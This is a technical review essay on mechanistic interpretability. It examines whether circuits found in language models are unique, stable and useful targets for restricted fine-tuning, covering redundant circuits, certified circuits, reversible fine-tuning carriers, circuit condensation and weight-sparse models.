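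Their definition separates components worth changing from components that do the task, but their experiments don't compare the two. To compare them, they would need to find the circuit that performs the task after training, measure its overlap with the adaptation circuit, and train each from the same starting point. They tried the method on one language model, Gemma-3-4B, which learned to name birds from photographs. Training 17% of the model gave 71.3% accuracy and training all of it gave 68.0%, but this experiment had no random control.

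Hase, Bansal and colleagues raised an earlier form of this objection in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which studied methods for changing a single fact in a language model. Causal tracing locates a fact by corrupting the input, then restoring the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brings back the right answer. Hase and colleagues found that the results of causal tracing were a poor guide to which layers were best to edit.

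The residual stream makes this less surprising. If an early MLP writes "Paris" into the stream, a later MLP can learn to write something that outweighs it, so the edit works even though the early MLP still supplies the old fact. In this example, the circuit was identified correctly before the edit and has not moved. So even if we could predict perfectly how circuits change, we still would not know which components to train.

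## Is there a single circuit to find?

Several different circuits for the same task could pass the faithfulness test, although the discussion so far has assumed that there is only one. The test only measures whether a circuit is enough to perform the task, so if two pass, it gives no reason to believe that the model works by one rather than the other. A mask built from either one would then depend partly on which circuit the search happened to find.

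### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each send a signal of 1 when the model should give a certain answer. The answer's score is the sum of the two signals, capped at 1. If a researcher ablates only one head, the other keeps the score at 1, so each head looks unimportant when tested alone. The score drops to 0 only if she ablates both.

A search that removes components one at a time will drop A, since removing it changes nothing, and then keep B, since removing B as well would lose the answer. If it starts with B, it keeps A instead. A search that uses gradients at the clean run keeps neither. The signals add up to 2 there, well above the cap, so a small change to either head has no effect and both score zero. EAP-IG can give both heads a positive score because it averages gradients between the clean and corrupted runs. If both signals fade together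 along that path, their sum is below the cap for the second half, and each head scores 0.5.

Chen, Yang and two colleagues, who later co-wrote *Navigating by Old Maps*, describe such arrangements as logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). Heads A and B form an OR gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all of its inputs, and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes a share. A researcher can test an input by corrupting it in a clean run (noising) or restoring it in a corrupted run (denoising).

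| Gate | Corrupt one input in a clean run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Full effect | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Full effect |
| ADDER | Partial effect | Partial effect |

Most circuit searches use noising, so they miss at least part of every OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues propose searching with both noising and denoising, then comparing the results. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. The two searches must be equally strict, or some ADDER edges are misclassified. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically linked backup routes for the same function.

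They also work out that the smallest faithful circuit needs every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. A *complete* circuit, meaning one whose removal makes the task fail, needs every input of the OR gates. A search for the smallest faithful circuit therefore leaves out spare components by design.

This causes trouble in training. Suppose someone wants the model to stop giving the answer, and her search returned only A. Reducing A's signal to 0 doesn't stop the answer, because B still supplies 1. Training might instead change A's signal to −1, which cancels B's. The model then stops giving the answer on the training examples, but B is unchanged, so the answer will return on any input that activates B and not A.

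Unlike A and B, redundant components in real models don't always work at the same time. The backup name movers in the indirect object circuit do little until the regular name movers are turned off. Redundancy does seem to be common, though. Senthil Kumar removed edges one at a time from circuits found in eight unmodified models, across four tasks. In the median circuit, no single removal lowered accuracy by five points or more. Some of these edges may still matter in combination.

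### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a different group (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched for circuits that perform the same task but differ as much as possible. They used gradient descent to learn which edges of GPT-2 to keep. The loss penalised wrong answers, the number of edges kept, and any remaining ability to do the task when those edges were removed. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing any of its edges. They tested each circuit with all other edges set to zero.

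On the sentences about Mary and John, one circuit had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289, out of about 32,500. Both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the two circuits' combined edges. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tests, the overlap between two circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. They contrast this with the *hydra effect*, in which another component takes over after an important one is ablated.

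But the two circuits aren't independent the way A and B are. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second circuit could replace the first, accuracy should not have fallen so far. Perhaps both circuits depend on the edges they share, or perhaps the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit once the first is gone.

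The circuits also seem to share a small core, surrounded by edges that vary from run to run. Across 20 runs of the search, only 11 of the 7,382 edges found appeared in every circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues take this small overlap as evidence against a common core. But the circuits had only 929 edges on average, less than 3% of the graph, and 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. And the 11 shared edges gave over 90% accuracy by themselves.

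Chen, Jin and colleagues then tried to show that the core isn't essential. They reduced it to three edges, which lead from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. These edges alone gave 86.7% accuracy. Removing the three edges from the circuits they had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. When they excluded the edges from the search, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

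They did find good circuits without the three edges after splitting the sentences into two groups by which name comes first. But the right answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore choose by position without detecting which name is repeated, so these may be circuits for an easier task.

They found that removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain because the edges form a chain, and cutting a chain once should stop the signal as well as cutting it twice.

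The low overlap may matter less than it seems for masks, because a mask selects components, and GPT-2 small has only 156 components (heads and MLPs). Two circuits with more than 1,100 edges each probably involve most of the same components, so they could give nearly the same mask.

### How the circuit depends on the test and the data

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that go into a faithfulness test, including whether to ablate components or edges, what to replace their outputs with, and at which tokens to do so. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made all the same choices.

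Miller and colleagues argue that the scores partly reflect these choices, because the ablation method determines what the circuit has to do. For instance, ablating with averages over similar sentences keeps the information about where the names are, but ablating with zeros removes it, so the circuit has to supply it.

The order of a search can also affect which circuit it finds. ACDC, an early automatic method, tries removing edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. Chen, Jin and colleagues varied only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, of which 174 appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the average rose to 2,195 edges, of which only 302 appeared in every run. OR gates would produce this kind of variation, since ACDC drops whichever head it visits first.

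A stricter test gives more consistent circuits. With another method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4% when the circuits only had to get the names right, and 34.0% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Chen, Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra edges help match the general output and have little to do with the task. But a test that covers only two names also accepts circuits that work differently from the model, which would make the number of rival circuits look larger than it is.

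Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much circuits depend on the data. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each, they made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random, with replacement, from the original dataset, and ran the search again on each one. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. It was higher with newly generated examples (0.790) and reworded prompts (0.799).

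Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across examples was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients, using edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. With this much variation, the ranking of edges near the cut-off can easily change with the sample.

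They also compared seven versions of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On a task where the model has to complete a range of years with a later year, six of the seven circuits were about equally good, disagreeing with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs. Yet one of these six had 10 edges and shared only three of them with another, which had 28. The lowest overlap they report, 0.071, is less informative because it comes from circuits that don't explain much of the model's behavior. Those circuits, found on the sentences about Mary and John, had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs.

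Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable results don't prove that a task has several circuits. More data or better estimates could remove the instability, but if several circuits are equally good, no amount of data will single one out. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

### Different tasks, similar circuits

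A stable circuit can still be a poor place to make a targeted change. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models on six tasks, including addition, logic, science questions and the sentences about Mary and John. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of components. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples.

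They did this once with heads and whole MLP blocks as the components and once with single neurons. With heads and blocks, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for an individual example, across models and tasks, so the model seemed to use much the same parts for each example. With neurons, the circuit covered 3.9%.

But the circuits of heads and blocks weren't specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by just 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Addition was a partial exception, since ablating the heads and blocks that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

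In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits contained the same three attention heads and the same 14 MLP blocks, half of the 28 in the model. A mask built from any of these circuits would therefore leave at least half of the model's MLP weights trainable, whatever the task.

Li and Subramani also tried relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different way of passing credit back through the layers. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, by the same measure Méloux and colleagues used, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

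### Keeping only the stable components

One reply to these findings is to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on a few examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with any existing search method:

1. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$ and run the search on what is left.
2. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component or edge ends up in the circuit.
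3. They keep those that appear in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, such as 95%, and exclude those that are absent about as consistently.
4. They abstain on everything in between, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

This gives a guarantee because a run can't be affected by an edited example that it deletes. If someone changes $r$ examples, all of them are deleted in a share $p^r$ of the runs, and those runs come out the same as before. The change can therefore move a component's share by at most $1 - p^r$. The largest number of changes that still leaves a share above $\tau$ in the majority is

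$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee covers one changed example. To cover five at the same threshold, each run has to delete about 89% of the data, which requires a large dataset to begin with.

On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits, and both kinds reached 100% accuracy. Many of the edges in the ordinary circuits were therefore unnecessary for the tests. Anani and colleagues report that certification takes only about 2.4 times as much computation as a single search, because the runs can share most of their work.

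The guarantee covers changes to the dataset, but not a different search method or ablation rule, and it doesn't make the circuit unique. If either head A or head B would do, a search that always visits A first drops A and keeps B in every run. The method then certifies B as part of the circuit and A as outside it. If which head is kept depends on the examples, each may appear in about half of the runs. The method then abstains on both, and the certified circuit contains neither of the heads that produce the answer.

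### Does an edit need the only circuit?

Another reply is that someone who wants to change a model only needs a circuit that is enough to produce the new behaviour, even if it isn't the only one. This seems right for teaching a model something new, since fine-tuning randomly chosen heads taught the model to judge sentiment almost as well as fine-tuning the circuit's heads did. But that result also leaves little reason to look for a circuit first.

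A and B show that a sufficient circuit isn't enough for removing a behaviour. The mask should cover a complete circuit, meaning every component that can carry the behaviour. Researchers can check this before training by ablating everything in the mask. If the behaviour continues, something outside the mask can produce it.

Having several circuits for one task could help protect other behaviours. Suppose one task can use either A or B, and another task needs A. Someone who wants to strengthen the first task could train B and leave A alone. *Navigating by Old Maps* accounts for such alternatives by translating circuits into logical formulas and counting the requirements that can't all be met together. Just listing the components that two circuits share would overstate the conflict between tasks.

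The neuron circuits in Li and Subramani's study also look more promising as targets for fine-tuning than circuits of heads and whole MLP blocks. But the study's figures come from ablation, and neurons that matter to only one task before fine-tuning could still affect other tasks once their weights change.

An explanation is harder to defend when more than one circuit fits the test results. If two circuits implement the same rule in different parts of the model, the description of the rule can still be correct, and only the claim about its location needs correcting. But two circuits can also implement different rules that agree on every test sentence. Either circuit would then seem to explain the model, even though their rules give different results on new sentences.

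The three-edge circuit may be an example. It runs through head 7 of layer 10, which Wang and colleagues classed as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of names it attends to. With its query and key inputs cut off, the head should attend equally to every position. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", so "Mary" would have the higher score without any step that detects a repeated name. If the circuit works this way, its accuracy should be close to chance when the text also mentions Mary twice. The full model still got most such cases right.

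## Can training itself gather a behaviour into a small part of the model?

A circuit search leaves the model as it is and may return any of several circuits for the same task. Some researchers instead train the model until the behaviour depends on a part small enough to test thoroughly. They have tried this with fine-tuning updates, behaviours a model already has, and whole models trained from scratch.

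### Shrinking a fine-tuning update

In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way, with all its weights free to change. They then look for the smallest part of the weight change that still produces the new behaviour, and keep training that part as they shrink it. They call the result a *carrier* and the method Loss-Constrained Dual Descent.

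The carrier is a masked update like the one in the first section, but here training also learns the mask. Each row $j$ of a weight matrix has a gate $r_j$ and each column $k$ has a gate $c_k$, all of them 0 or 1, and the mask is their product:

$$M_{jk} = r_j\,c_k$$

The change to a weight is kept only if the gates for its row and its column are both open. In a matrix of four rows and four columns, opening two row gates and two column gates keeps 4 of the 16 changes. Each layer has eight sets of gates, three for the MLP and five for attention.

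A gate is open when a trainable number behind it, $\theta_i$, is above zero. Training tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta,\,\Delta W} \sum_i \sigma(\theta_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} \le \epsilon$$

where $\sigma$ squashes each $\theta_i$ to a value between 0 and 1, so that the sum is a smooth stand-in for the number of open gates. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $\epsilon$ is a cap on it. $\Delta W$ appears under the minimum because the weight changes keep adapting as gates close.

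In practice, the program adds the gate count to the task loss, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. After each step it compares a running average of the task loss, $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$, with the cap and updates the strength:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda \cdot \exp\left(-\eta\,\frac{\hat{\mathcal{L}} - \epsilon}{\epsilon}\right)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and a loss 20% below the cap, $\lambda$ grows by about 2%, which pushes more gates shut. If the loss exceeds the cap, $\lambda$ shrinks and the remaining weights have time to recover. Lin and colleagues freeze the matrices that turn tokens into vectors at the input and score tokens at the output, so the behaviour can't move there.

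They tried three behaviours, each with 5,000 training examples: answering every instruction with "I don't know", refusing harmful requests, and writing like Shakespeare. The table shows how much of the mask they could close and how well each behaviour survived. Results for the first two are the percentage of responses that showed the behaviour. Another language model scored the Shakespearean style from 0 to 5.

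| Behaviour | Model | Mask closed | Original model | After fine-tuning | Carrier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Qwen3-0.6B | 78.0% | 0.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| | DeepSeek-8B | 73.4% | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| | Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Refusal | Qwen3-0.6B | 74.5% | 32.0 | 94.0 | 88.5 |
| | DeepSeek-8B | 81.4% | 47.5 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
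| | Mistral-7B | 59.3% | 25.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 84.4% | 76.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Style | Qwen3-0.6B | 41.2% | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| | DeepSeek-8B | 54.5% | 0.01 | 1.73 | 0.98 |
| | Mistral-7B | 50.5% | 0.07 | 1.75 | 1.18 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 29.9% | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

The carriers preserve the first two behaviours well, but they keep only 28% to 66% of what fine-tuning added to the style score. They aren't very small either, since the smallest leaves about 16% of the mask open and the largest leaves 70%.

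Lin and colleagues read the larger carriers for style as a sign that style is spread more widely through the model than refusal is. But they also let the task loss rise by only 1% for style, compared with 30% for "I don't know" and 30% or 50% for refusal in three of the four models. A higher limit can increase the closed share, which rose from 72% to 91% on Qwen's refusals when the limit was raised from 0.05% to 10%. The fairest comparison is between refusal and style on Qwen, where both had a limit of 1%. The closed share was still higher for refusal, at 74.5% against 41.2% for style, so their reading may well be right.

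Adapting the weights was important for making the carrier small. When Lin and colleagues froze the fine-tuned weights of DeepSeek-8B and learned only the gates for refusal, they could close 28% or 34% of the mask, depending on the loss, compared with 81% when the weights could adapt. The gates-only versions refused slightly more harmful requests, so the comparison isn't at equal fidelity. The result suggests that training partly creates the small carrier, and that searching the fine-tuned model might not have found one of that size.

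Shrinking the update also undid some side effects. Fine-tuning Mistral to refuse lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 59.8% to 50.1%, while the carrier alone scored 57.0%. Across refusal and style, the carrier's MMLU score was closer to the original model's than the fully fine-tuned model's was in seven of eight cases. But Lin and colleagues didn't train an equally small random set of rows and columns for comparison, and earlier experiments with random controls suggest that this would also have reduced the side effects.

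### What "necessary by construction" establishes

Lin and colleagues write that a carrier is sufficient for the behaviour and "by construction, necessary for it". The necessity follows from the formula, which leaves every weight outside the carrier at its original value. Setting the carrier's changes to zero therefore restores the original model exactly and removes whatever fine-tuning added.

But the same argument applies to any fine-tuned model. Subtracting the whole update after ordinary fine-tuning restores the original model, and so does removing a LoRA adapter. If someone trained only a random tenth of the weights, that tenth would also be necessary by construction. We can conclude from the argument only that the change is confined to the trained weights, which is true of every masked update.

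It also applies only to the carrier as a whole, because some of its channels may duplicate each other. The penalty on open gates makes duplicates less likely but does not rule them out.

The behaviour also doesn't happen only in the carrier. Vicuna refused 76.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and would do so again if the carrier were removed. To refuse selectively, a model also has to recognise that a request is harmful. The original weights may do all of the recognising, with the carrier only making a refusal more likely afterwards. Or the carrier may react to certain alarming words, whatever the request is about. These two possibilities predict different mistakes, but both fit the same mask and the same refusal rates, so we know where the change is but not what it does.

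Lin and colleagues also revert the trained behaviours through the model's input alone, which is a risk where the behaviour is a safeguard.

### Circuit Condensation

Senthil Kumar applies training to behaviours that a model already has. The method, Circuit Condensation, leaves weights free to change throughout the model but makes the behaviour depend on fewer and fewer connections. It starts with every edge open and repeats four steps:

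1. **Rank.** Score the open edges with EAP-IG.
2. **Prune.** Close the lowest-scoring 30%. A component at the end of a closed edge receives the activation from a corrupted prompt instead of the clean one.
3. **Heal.** Train a LoRA adapter for up to 500 steps so that the pruned model's next-token probabilities match the original model's.
4. **Accept or restore.** Check accuracy on the task, both with the closed edges and with all edges open, and perplexity on other text. If accuracy has dropped by more than five points, or perplexity has risen by more than 5%, go back to the last accepted state and try a smaller cut.

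The healing step uses the original model's probabilities as the target because an adapter trained on the right answers could relearn the task through whatever path was left. The resulting small circuit would then have little to do with the original model.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours on eight models with up to four billion parameters: the sentences about Mary and John, continuing a repeated pattern, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing the documentation of a Python function. In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the condensed circuit had fewer edges than the circuit EAP-IG found in the unmodified model. It was 8.1 times smaller on average, with averages of about 18 times for the names and for repeated patterns, but only 5.1 for verbs and 2.7 for documentation. In the other two combinations, the condensed circuit had about twice as many edges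 as the EAP-IG circuit.

The loop might find smaller circuits only because it searches better, since it ranks the edges again after every cut. To check, Senthil Kumar ran it without the healing step, so that no weights changed. The circuits were then larger than the condensed ones in 29 of 32 settings, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Healing without pruning didn't concentrate the behaviour either, so the small circuits required both steps.

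The effect was specific to the chosen behaviour. After training condensed the task with the names, an ordinary search in the adapted model typically found a circuit for it 16 times smaller than before. Circuits for the other three behaviours stayed the same size at the median.

### A smaller circuit for the indirect object

For the task with the names, the condensed circuit can be compared with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small. The table compares the condensed circuit with one that EAP-IG found in the unmodified model at the same accuracy. The figures are medians over three seeds.

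| | Condensed | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 58 | 256 |
| Heads | 24 | 61 |
| Heads with a published role | 17 | 25 |
| Heads without one | 7 | 36 |

A researcher inspecting the condensed circuit would spend much less time on unexplained heads. But the circuit omits nine of the 26 known heads, including three of the eight backup name movers. A ranking based on the intact model may score these backups low. Senthil Kumar calls the result a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

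According to the published account, the S-inhibition heads carry the information about which name to avoid. In another test, Senthil Kumar swapped these heads' signals between pairs of prompts. The answer changed as the account predicts in 93.0% of pairs for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for the circuit from the unmodified model, and 64.5% for the unmodified model itself.

The published account therefore fits the condensed circuit better than it fits the model it was written about. Pruning may have removed other routes that had kept the answer from changing. If so, the circuit is easier to explain partly because it now computes the answer somewhat differently.

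### Testing every subset

The main benefit of a small circuit is that researchers can test it exhaustively. A circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, and a computer can try them all. With 400 edges there are $2^{400}$, far too many to try.

Nineteen of the 96 runs produced circuits of 13 edges or fewer. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each circuit and found that 11 were exactly minimal, meaning no smaller subset of their edges did the task well enough. Seven others had one to three more edges than they needed, and the last had 12 edges when 3 were enough.

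Seventeen of these 19 circuits come from the two Gemma models, where the limit on perplexity rarely stopped the pruning. None of the circuits for verb agreement was small enough to test exhaustively, and the largest circuit in the study had 1,976 edges. Exhaustive testing is therefore possible after condensation in some cases, but not in most.

The procedure has side effects. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst case, although the models had met the 5% limit on the text used during training. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 points. The circuits can also fail under a different ablation rule. When Senthil Kumar replaced the closed edges with average activations, two of the circuits for documentation dropped to zero accuracy, while another still scored 92%.

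Senthil Kumar also doesn't teach the condensed circuits anything new, so the study leaves open the most important question for circuit-restricted fine-tuning, which is whether these circuits would be better places to train than ordinary ones.

### Models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train small models on Python code, keeping them simple from the start by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

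They then look for circuits on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they find the smallest circuit that keeps the loss below a set level when they replace everything outside it with its average activation. These circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

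These circuits also have much finer parts. Each component is a single neuron or channel, and each edge is one nonzero weight. A mask could therefore select individual edges, unlike in an ordinary transformer, though Gao and colleagues don't use their circuits for fine-tuning.

The circuit for quotation marks has 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

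In a more demanding task, a model has to predict whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This suggests two ways to make the model fail. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list twice. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list only once. Both predictions were correct, and very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

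This is an explanation in the demanding sense, because it predicted errors on new inputs. But the method needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training to reach the same ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't scaled it beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Leo Gao thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever train the most capable models this way, but he hopes to build a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-3 (leogao, 2025).

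Even in these models, few components are used for only one task. The four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 edges in total, of which the circuit uses 9. Fine-tuning those components could also affect whatever the other 32 edges do. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses this problem by trying to explain individual weights over the whole training distribution instead of one task at a time.

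The circuits may also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match what the models really compute. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing components with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces their main results but presents evidence that the circuits are unfaithful.

### Does a smaller circuit mean a simpler computation?

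*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that researchers commonly treat smaller circuits as more interpretable. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they spent about a day of work on each of three circuits to find out what it does.

An edge count leaves out everything that happens inside the components. Suppose one MLP doubles a number and a later MLP adds three. Training could teach the first MLP to do both, which would make the second unnecessary. The circuit would then have fewer edges, but the model would still perform both operations.

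Circuit Condensation counts each MLP as one component, so a circuit with few components can still contain a lot of computation. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons and about 4.7 million weights. In the smaller Gemma model, three edges were enough to complete a function's documentation with 97% accuracy. This task requires the model to pick out the right argument from those listed at the top of the function. Most of that work must happen inside the few components that the edges connect, and those components are as hard to interpret as before.

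The adapter could also hide complexity. It spans the whole model and increases its parameter count by about 1% to 2%. In the four models where Senthil Kumar measured the changes, the largest were in the MLPs, and the edge count doesn't measure what happens inside them.

In one control, accuracy was no better than guessing with every edge closed, so the adapter can't do the task alone. In another, replacing the heads that feed the output with other heads from the same layers reduced accuracy to chance or below in 30 of 32 circuits, so the choice of heads matters. But neither control shows whether healing moved computation from the pruned components into the remaining ones. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the edge counts exclude computation inside the components and the adapter, and that matching the original model's outputs doesn't guarantee the same internal process.

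Edge counts also depend on the training method. Senthil Kumar tried learning the gates and the adapter together, much as Lin and colleagues do, instead of pruning in rounds. In 20 of 32 settings, none of the configurations tested gave an acceptable circuit. But on the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2, this method found a circuit of 5 edges, where condensation had stopped at 58. Both circuits met the limits on accuracy and perplexity, so the difference in size presumably comes from the training method and not from the complexity of the task.

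This also limits what "exactly minimal" can mean. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes several kinds of minimal circuit. In a *locally minimal* circuit, removing any single part breaks the behaviour, but removing several at once might not. For example, if one part adds 1 to a score and another subtracts 1, removing either spoils the result, but removing both leaves it unchanged. In a *subset-minimal* circuit, removing any group of parts breaks the behaviour. A *cardinally minimal* circuit is the smallest in the model that produces the behaviour. Testing every subset of a condensed circuit rules out a smaller circuit within it, but not a smaller one that includes edges outside it.

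Even for the same two models, which one has the smaller circuit can depend on how faithful the circuit has to be. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one that also learned to cope with small disturbances of its input, chosen to make it fail. Both still chose the right name in over 99% of the sentences about Mary and John.

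The second model's internal representations were simpler by the usual measures. Elimadi used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. On the sentences with names, 1,196 features were active in the second model, compared with 1,612 in the first. The results for the circuits were less consistent. The table shows how many edges each model needed to reach a given level of faithfulness.

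| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% faithfulness, the model with ordinary training has the smaller circuit, but at 95% it needs eight times as many edges as the other model. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a real circuit, and from that threshold up, the other model's circuit is never larger. Even then, a study that reports circuit size at a single threshold could find either a tie or an eightfold difference, depending on the threshold. The tested sizes were also far apart, so the ties may hide smaller differences.

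Optimising for a simple description can even produce a false one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a circuit-tracing tool on a toy model whose computation is known. The tool can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations. The description then gives the right outputs but doesn't show how the model computes them. In Circuit Condensation, training changes the model as well as the description, so the model might come to actually use such a shortcut. The shortcut would still be a poor guide to how the original model worked.

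The objection is weaker for weight-sparse models, where each component is a single neuron or channel with few connections, which leaves little room for hidden complexity. The size of Lin and colleagues' carriers measures only how much of the weight change remains, and a small change can work by redirecting large, complicated mechanisms already in the original model.

If a condensed circuit has kept the original computation, it should fail where the original model fails, which provides a partial test. Senthil Kumar used each circuit's confidence in its answer to predict the original model's mistakes. The score is the chance that the circuit is less confident on a question the original model gets wrong than on one it gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. Condensed circuits had a median score of 0.894, while circuits of the same size from the unmodified models scored 0.645.

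That comparison favours condensation, because an ordinary circuit cut down to so few edges often no longer works. Full-size ordinary circuits predicted the original model's mistakes better than the condensed ones did in all 11 settings, with a median of 0.981. In four of those settings, however, the full-size "circuit" was the entire model, so it predicted the mistakes perfectly without explaining them.

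## Does knowing which weights changed explain what the model learned?

There are three levels of explanation for a fine-tuning update. A *location report* lists the weights or components that changed. A *functional account* describes what each one did before and after fine-tuning. A *scorable prediction* specifies how the model will behave on untried inputs, so that a test can prove it wrong.

In the invented example where training makes GPT-2 small answer "John" instead of "Mary", the location report is the list of 26 heads. A functional account might be that the S-inhibition heads, which used to direct the name movers away from the repeated name, now direct them towards it. If so, the model should still answer "John" when the prompt begins with John running into Tom, and an answer of "Tom" would prove the account wrong.

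A prediction of the model's behavior has to follow from the account of its weight changes, because anyone can find out what the model does by running it. The prediction should also be more accurate than a guess by someone who has seen the training examples but knows nothing about the weights. Otherwise the account may be true, but we could have learned as much from the training data.

Most of the evidence about circuit-restricted training shows only which weights changed, not what the model learned. Studies of the indirect object circuit and of weight-sparse models did predict new errors, but the models they explained had not been fine-tuned.

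### Reinforcement learning changes few weights by itself

Reinforcement learning can leave most of a model's weights unchanged, but the resulting models are still not well understood. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards or preferences instead of from examples of the desired output. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten published models before and after this training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, even though none had been frozen. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

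They then reran the training from the start for two training methods, with a mask that let only the previously changed weights change. The masked runs ended with almost the same weights as the unmasked runs. For one method 94.0% of the weights matched, and for the other 90.5% did. With a slightly looser tolerance, all of them matched. Average accuracy was a little higher with the mask, at 41.9% against 40.3% and 72.2% against 69.8%.

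The list of changed weights explains almost nothing about what the model learned. It is about as good as such a list can be, since training only those weights reproduces the trained model. But in one of the models, which has eight billion parameters, the list would have about 1.5 billion entries. They lie in nearly every layer and matrix, so the list doesn't narrow down which part of the model to study. The changes can't be reduced to a few directions either, because the average update has over 99% of the highest possible rank.

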